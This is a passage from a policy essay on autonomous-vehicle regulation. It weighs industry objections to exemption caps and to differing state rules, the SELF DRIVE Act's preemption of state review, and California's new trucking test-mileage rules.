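Companies object that caps make it hard to pay for a factory. Owens (2025), in an essay with a disclaimer that it doesn't necessarily reflect the views of the driverless-vehicle company Nuro, argues that federal regulators should use their existing powers to give manufacturers enough certainty to invest in production at scale. Brown (2026), in *2026 Is an Inflection Point for Autonomy, If Policy Keeps Pace*, similarly claims that policy, not technology, will determine how fast fleets can deploy the vehicles. Waymo's freeway problems suggest that technology still partly determines the pace. But the point about investment is a good one, because a company can plan much more easily around a cap that rises when the company meets published conditions than around a fixed limit or a regulator's unexplained delay.

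The other complaint is that state rules differ. In a 2025 survey by AVIA, the industry association whose members include Waymo, Zoox, Uber and Volvo, more than 93% of industry chief executives chose a federal policy framework as the most important step towards safe deployment, according to Ahsan and colleagues. Differing rules are a particular burden for trucks, which cross state lines, and separate paperwork for the same software in every state would add cost without adding much evidence. Lawyers at Sidley also point out that California will be the only state with a minimum test mileage, and that demonstrating safety statistically would take far more driving than California requires. That criticism is correct, but it supports a higher threshold or a different kind of evidence as much as it supports no threshold.

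The SELF DRIVE Act, the bill in Congress that would raise the exemption limit, would also, according to Sidley, bar states from restricting the introduction of an automated driving system into interstate commerce if its manufacturer had developed a safety case. If a federal agency reviews the safety case properly and can reject it, one good review could replace many weaker ones. But if the manufacturer only has to write the safety case, the bill would remove California's review without replacing it.

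States also know things that a national regulator may not, such as which roads flood and how fire crews reach a downtown district. A national review of the driving software could therefore leave states free to restrict its use where local conditions cause trouble. California's new trucking rules already avoid some duplication. A company must drive 500,000 miles at each testing stage, and it can count up to 400,000 from other states if it supplies the same reports. The remaining 100,000 must be driven in California.
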